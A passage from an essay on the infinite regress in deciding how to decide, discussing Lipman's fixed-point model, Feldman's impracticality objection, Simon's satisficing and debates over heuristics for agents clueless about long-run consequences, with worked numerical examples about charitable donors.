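The regress over later choices is different, because an agent who could think instantly and effortlessly would lose nothing by deliberating but could still be clueless about the next ten thousand years.

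### Whether anyone is caught in it

People do stop thinking and act, so it is reasonable to ask, as Holly Smith (1991) did in *Deciding How to Decide*, whether there is a regress problem. The regress arises only if a rational person must decide how to make each decision before she makes it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a similar assumption in 1949. If acting intelligently always required planning the act first, and planning is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly, nobody could ever begin. By the same reasoning, a donor who stops deliberating after an hour hasn't been irrational just because she never decided how long to spend choosing the one-hour limit.

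This explains how she can stop, but not why an hour is a better choice than a minute or a year. The usual answer is that the best stopping point is the one with the highest expected value, but then she must again account for the time and effort that calculation takes.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, argues that optimising can therefore be "positively irrational" in some circumstances, because finding the best choice can cost too much relative to what that choice achieves. His argument uses a simple model of a firm's decision, adapted from the more abstract treatment in Mongin and Walliser (1988), *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. If the donor in the first example spent 2 units on each level of deciding how to decide, ten levels would use up almost everything the best rule could have given her. Mongin admits that his conclusions depend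 on the model's assumptions, and it matters whether each level costs as much as the one before.

Economists often reply that they are only describing choices, and that any sensible act can be represented as the best one available once all its downsides are included. Mongin thinks the regress, properly stated, undermines this more cautious claim as well. Lipman set out to defend a version of that claim.

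### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman starts with the available actions and the person's uncertainty about them, which he represents as a set of states she considers possible. Some of these states may be logically impossible. If the 500-digit number is prime, a state in which it isn't prime contradicts arithmetic, but she can't rule that state out until she has done the calculation.

Lipman then adds every procedure the agent could use to work something out before acting. A procedure specifies what to compute first and, for each possible result, whether to act or to compute something else. She may be uncertain about these new options, for example how long a procedure will run, so Lipman enlarges the set of states. That gives her more to find out, which creates more procedures, and both sets keep growing.

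The regress ends if this process reaches a fixed point, where her options include every way of resolving her uncertainty and the states cover her uncertainty about every option. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on without end is generally not enough, because a procedure could use one computation from each level in turn and so belong to none of them. Lipman continues the levels with transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that if there is some limit, however large, on how many aspects of her uncertainty one computation can reveal, the sets of options and states eventually stop growing.

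The person never has to think through these levels, because they are steps the economist takes in building the model. Once the model includes all her options and how they look to her, Lipman sees no alternative to assuming that she picks the one that looks best. He concludes that an economist can consistently describe someone with limited abilities as choosing the best way to decide.

This result helps the economist more than the donor. Lipman proves that a complete model exists but doesn't show how to build it, and he takes the person's first impressions as given, however mistaken they are. If the donor has a gut feeling that another hour of thought is worthwhile, the model predicts that she will think for another hour, but she can't use it to check whether the feeling is right.

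A clueless donor may have no option that looks best to her. Lipman's proof that the sets stop growing requires very little structure in her preferences, but his last step requires such an option. She could therefore end up with a complete list of ways to deliberate but no ranking of them.

A related regress begins when she doesn't know which decision rule to use. She might be unsure whether to use maximality or Γ-maximin, and then unsure which theory to use for choosing under that uncertainty. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, looks for fixed points in this hierarchy of theories too.

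### A standard nobody can apply

Advice to maximise expected value may be impossible to follow even without a regress. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill can give her patient a treatment with a value of +75, which will certainly cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. She also has two other drugs, one of which would cure him completely (+100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she doesn't know which is which. Each has an expected value of 0, so she should prescribe the safe treatment, although one of the other drugs would be better.

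Because of cases like this, some utilitarians distinguish what makes an act right from how a person should choose. On one version of this view, the right act is the one that actually has the best results, and a person should look for it by calculating expected values.

Feldman replies that this procedure is harder to use than the standard it was meant to replace. To apply the standard, Dr. Jill would have to know what each treatment would lead to, but to calculate expected values, she has to list everything that each treatment *might* lead to, for all she knows, and give every item a value and a probability. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States. These make about 288 million pairs, which would take Dr. Jill nine years to write down at one pair per second.

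She could consider only the most salient options, but Feldman asks how she would know which outcomes are salient. His objection is about the size of the task, but shortening it this way leads back into the regress, because finding the best way to shorten a list is another task. A real doctor can avoid the regress because her training and other doctors' experience have already shortened the list.

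Separating the standard from the procedure is still useful if the procedure doesn't have to be calculation. The best length of deliberation may be the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the effort of thinking, even if nobody can work out what it is. A person can come close to it by habit. The regress then shows only that she can't calculate every decision, and leaves the standard intact. But she needs some reason to think her habits perform well by that standard.

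### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people often choose by what he called satisficing. They set an aspiration level, which is the least they would be satisfied with, and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one.

Suppose a donor looks at programmes one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 units, and examining one costs 2 units.

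| Aspiration level | Programmes examined, on average | Average value of the one chosen | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level is 80, which she could find using optimal stopping methods. But any level between 60 and 90 gets her within 5 units of the best result, so she can do nearly as well with a rough idea of what is available.

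If that rough idea is wrong and no programme is worth more than 70 units, a fixed level of 80 will keep her searching forever. Simon proposed letting the level fall when the search goes badly and rise when it goes well. Suppose she starts at 80 and lowers the level by 5 after each disappointment. She examines programmes worth 35, 62, 48 and 71, and takes the fourth because her level has fallen to 65. After subtracting 8 units for the four inspections, she is left with 63.

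If she had to prove that lowering the level by 5 was best, the regress would start again. Satisficing ends the regress only because she is allowed to start with a level she hasn't calculated and correct it as she learns what is available. According to Mongin, Simon thought that whether satisficing is more rational than optimising depends on the circumstances.

People can also deliberate less by adopting a general rule. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how individuals and institutions adopt rules and presumptions to avoid weighing costs and benefits in every case. If a foundation spends ten hours choosing a rule and applies it to 200 grants, the choice takes three minutes per grant. The foundation still has no calculation showing that ten hours was the right amount, but a mistake about that matters less when the time is spread over so many grants.

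Satisficing is harder for a clueless donor, because she has to recognise when a programme is good enough. If its total effects could be worth anywhere from −60 to +60 units, she can't say whether it reaches a level of 10. If she requires it to reach that level on every probability function, she may search forever, and if one function is enough, she may accept the first programme she sees. She would do better to set the level in terms of something she can observe, such as lives saved over the next ten years, but then she needs a reason to ignore the programme's other effects.

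### Ignoring the long run

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) address two problems that cluelessness creates for everyday decisions. People might be unable to choose at all, because even mundane acts could greatly affect the far future in unknown ways. Or morality might demand an absurd amount of work from them before each choice. Their solution relies on the difference between substantive rationality, which concerns what a person chooses, and procedural rationality, which concerns how she chooses it. They argue that it is often rational for clueless agents to use heuristics, or rules of thumb, that simplify or ignore information about long-run effects. Whether a particular rule is rational depends on features of the decision.

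Heuristics save effort, and Gigerenzer and Sturm report in "How (far) can rationality be naturalized?" (2011) that heuristic judgments can also be at least as accurate as those from methods that use more information and computation. For example, in "Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the rule of dividing the money equally among the available assets. None of the models did consistently better than equal division across seven data sets. For a portfolio of 25 assets, they estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division.

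Complex methods can do worse than simple ones because they treat errors in the data as information. Suppose the long-run effects of programmes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 units, and researchers' estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Taking the estimates at face value gives an average squared error of 100, while predicting zero every time gives 4. A statistician who knew both standard deviations would shrink each estimate to one twenty-sixth of its size and get an average squared error of 3.85, which is barely better than ignoring the research.

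The example's apparently strong support for Thorstad and Mogensen depends on its assumption that the effects vary around zero. If they varied around +60 or −60 instead, predicting zero would give an average squared error of 3,604, while taking the estimates at face value would still give 100. A clueless donor doesn't know the average and, unlike an investor, gets no feedback from which she could learn it.

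Gigerenzer and Sturm's own defence of heuristics shows this limit. They emphasise the fit between a rule and the environment where people use it, and a rule that works well in one environment may fail in another.

In his later book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad develops a consequentialist account of rational inquiry for people with limited time and ability. On an account like this, a person may not have to do calculations that are beyond her ability or would take too much time or effort, but an impartial donor can't use it to determine whether the off-target effects of an inquiry are good or bad.

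### What a heuristic has to track

DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic's verdict doesn't by itself explain why an act is better on impartial grounds. Someone who uses the heuristic to show that an act is impartially better must say why she believes its verdict tracks the act's total expected consequences, as an idealised version of herself would judge them.

The donor might appeal to experience. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has observed that obeying common-sense morality often seems to lead to unexpectedly good outcomes, and violating it to unexpectedly bad ones. DiGiovanni answers in an online post, *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, that this "just pushes the question back". The donor still needs a reason to think that a rule that works despite surprises on a local scale will also do so over thousands of years. Tomasik suggests that an altruist in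 1800 would have done well to promote peace and philosophical reflection, which is some evidence for those aims, but only from two centuries of human history.

DiGiovanni's demand doesn't restart the regress of deliberation costs, because it doesn't require the donor to work out the best way to justify her heuristic before using it, then the best way to work that out, and so on. He explicitly says that people don't need literal expected values to justify a preference. The idealised self in his standard isn't limited by the time or effort that thinking takes. He asks the actual donor only for a reason to expect her rule to agree with that self's judgment, and she may have one without further calculation. A doctor who follows a simple rule for chest pain can point to thousands of earlier patients, without also having to show that she spent the right amount of time reading about them.

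So the demand is fair, and it is hard to meet because evidence about total consequences is scarce, not because deliberation is costly.

Thorstad and Mogensen could reply that they are defending a way of deciding, and that a person can decide rationally without being justified in thinking her act has the better total consequences. DiGiovanni could accept this, since his argument concerns only preferences based on those consequences. But Thorstad and Mogensen also claim that heuristics produce "effective" decisions, which requires some measure of success. Choosing the charity whose name comes first in the alphabet is quicker than comparing how many lives each one saves, and it ignores the long run just as completely. The obvious reason to prefer the comparison is that it does better at saving lives in the near term. That is an excellent reason for anyone who cares about those lives, but it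 doesn't show that the comparison does better across all time.

The same difficulty affects rules about when to stop thinking. A donor might stop if ten hours of thought haven't changed her view. If there is an important consideration she hasn't thought of, and each hour gives her a 30% chance of noticing it, she will miss it only about 3% of the time. If the chance is 1% per hour, she will miss it about 90% of the time. Someone choosing a mortgage can learn from other borrowers how soon the important considerations usually turn up. But nobody has found all the considerations that bear on the total consequences of a donation, so the donor can't tell which rate is closer to her own.
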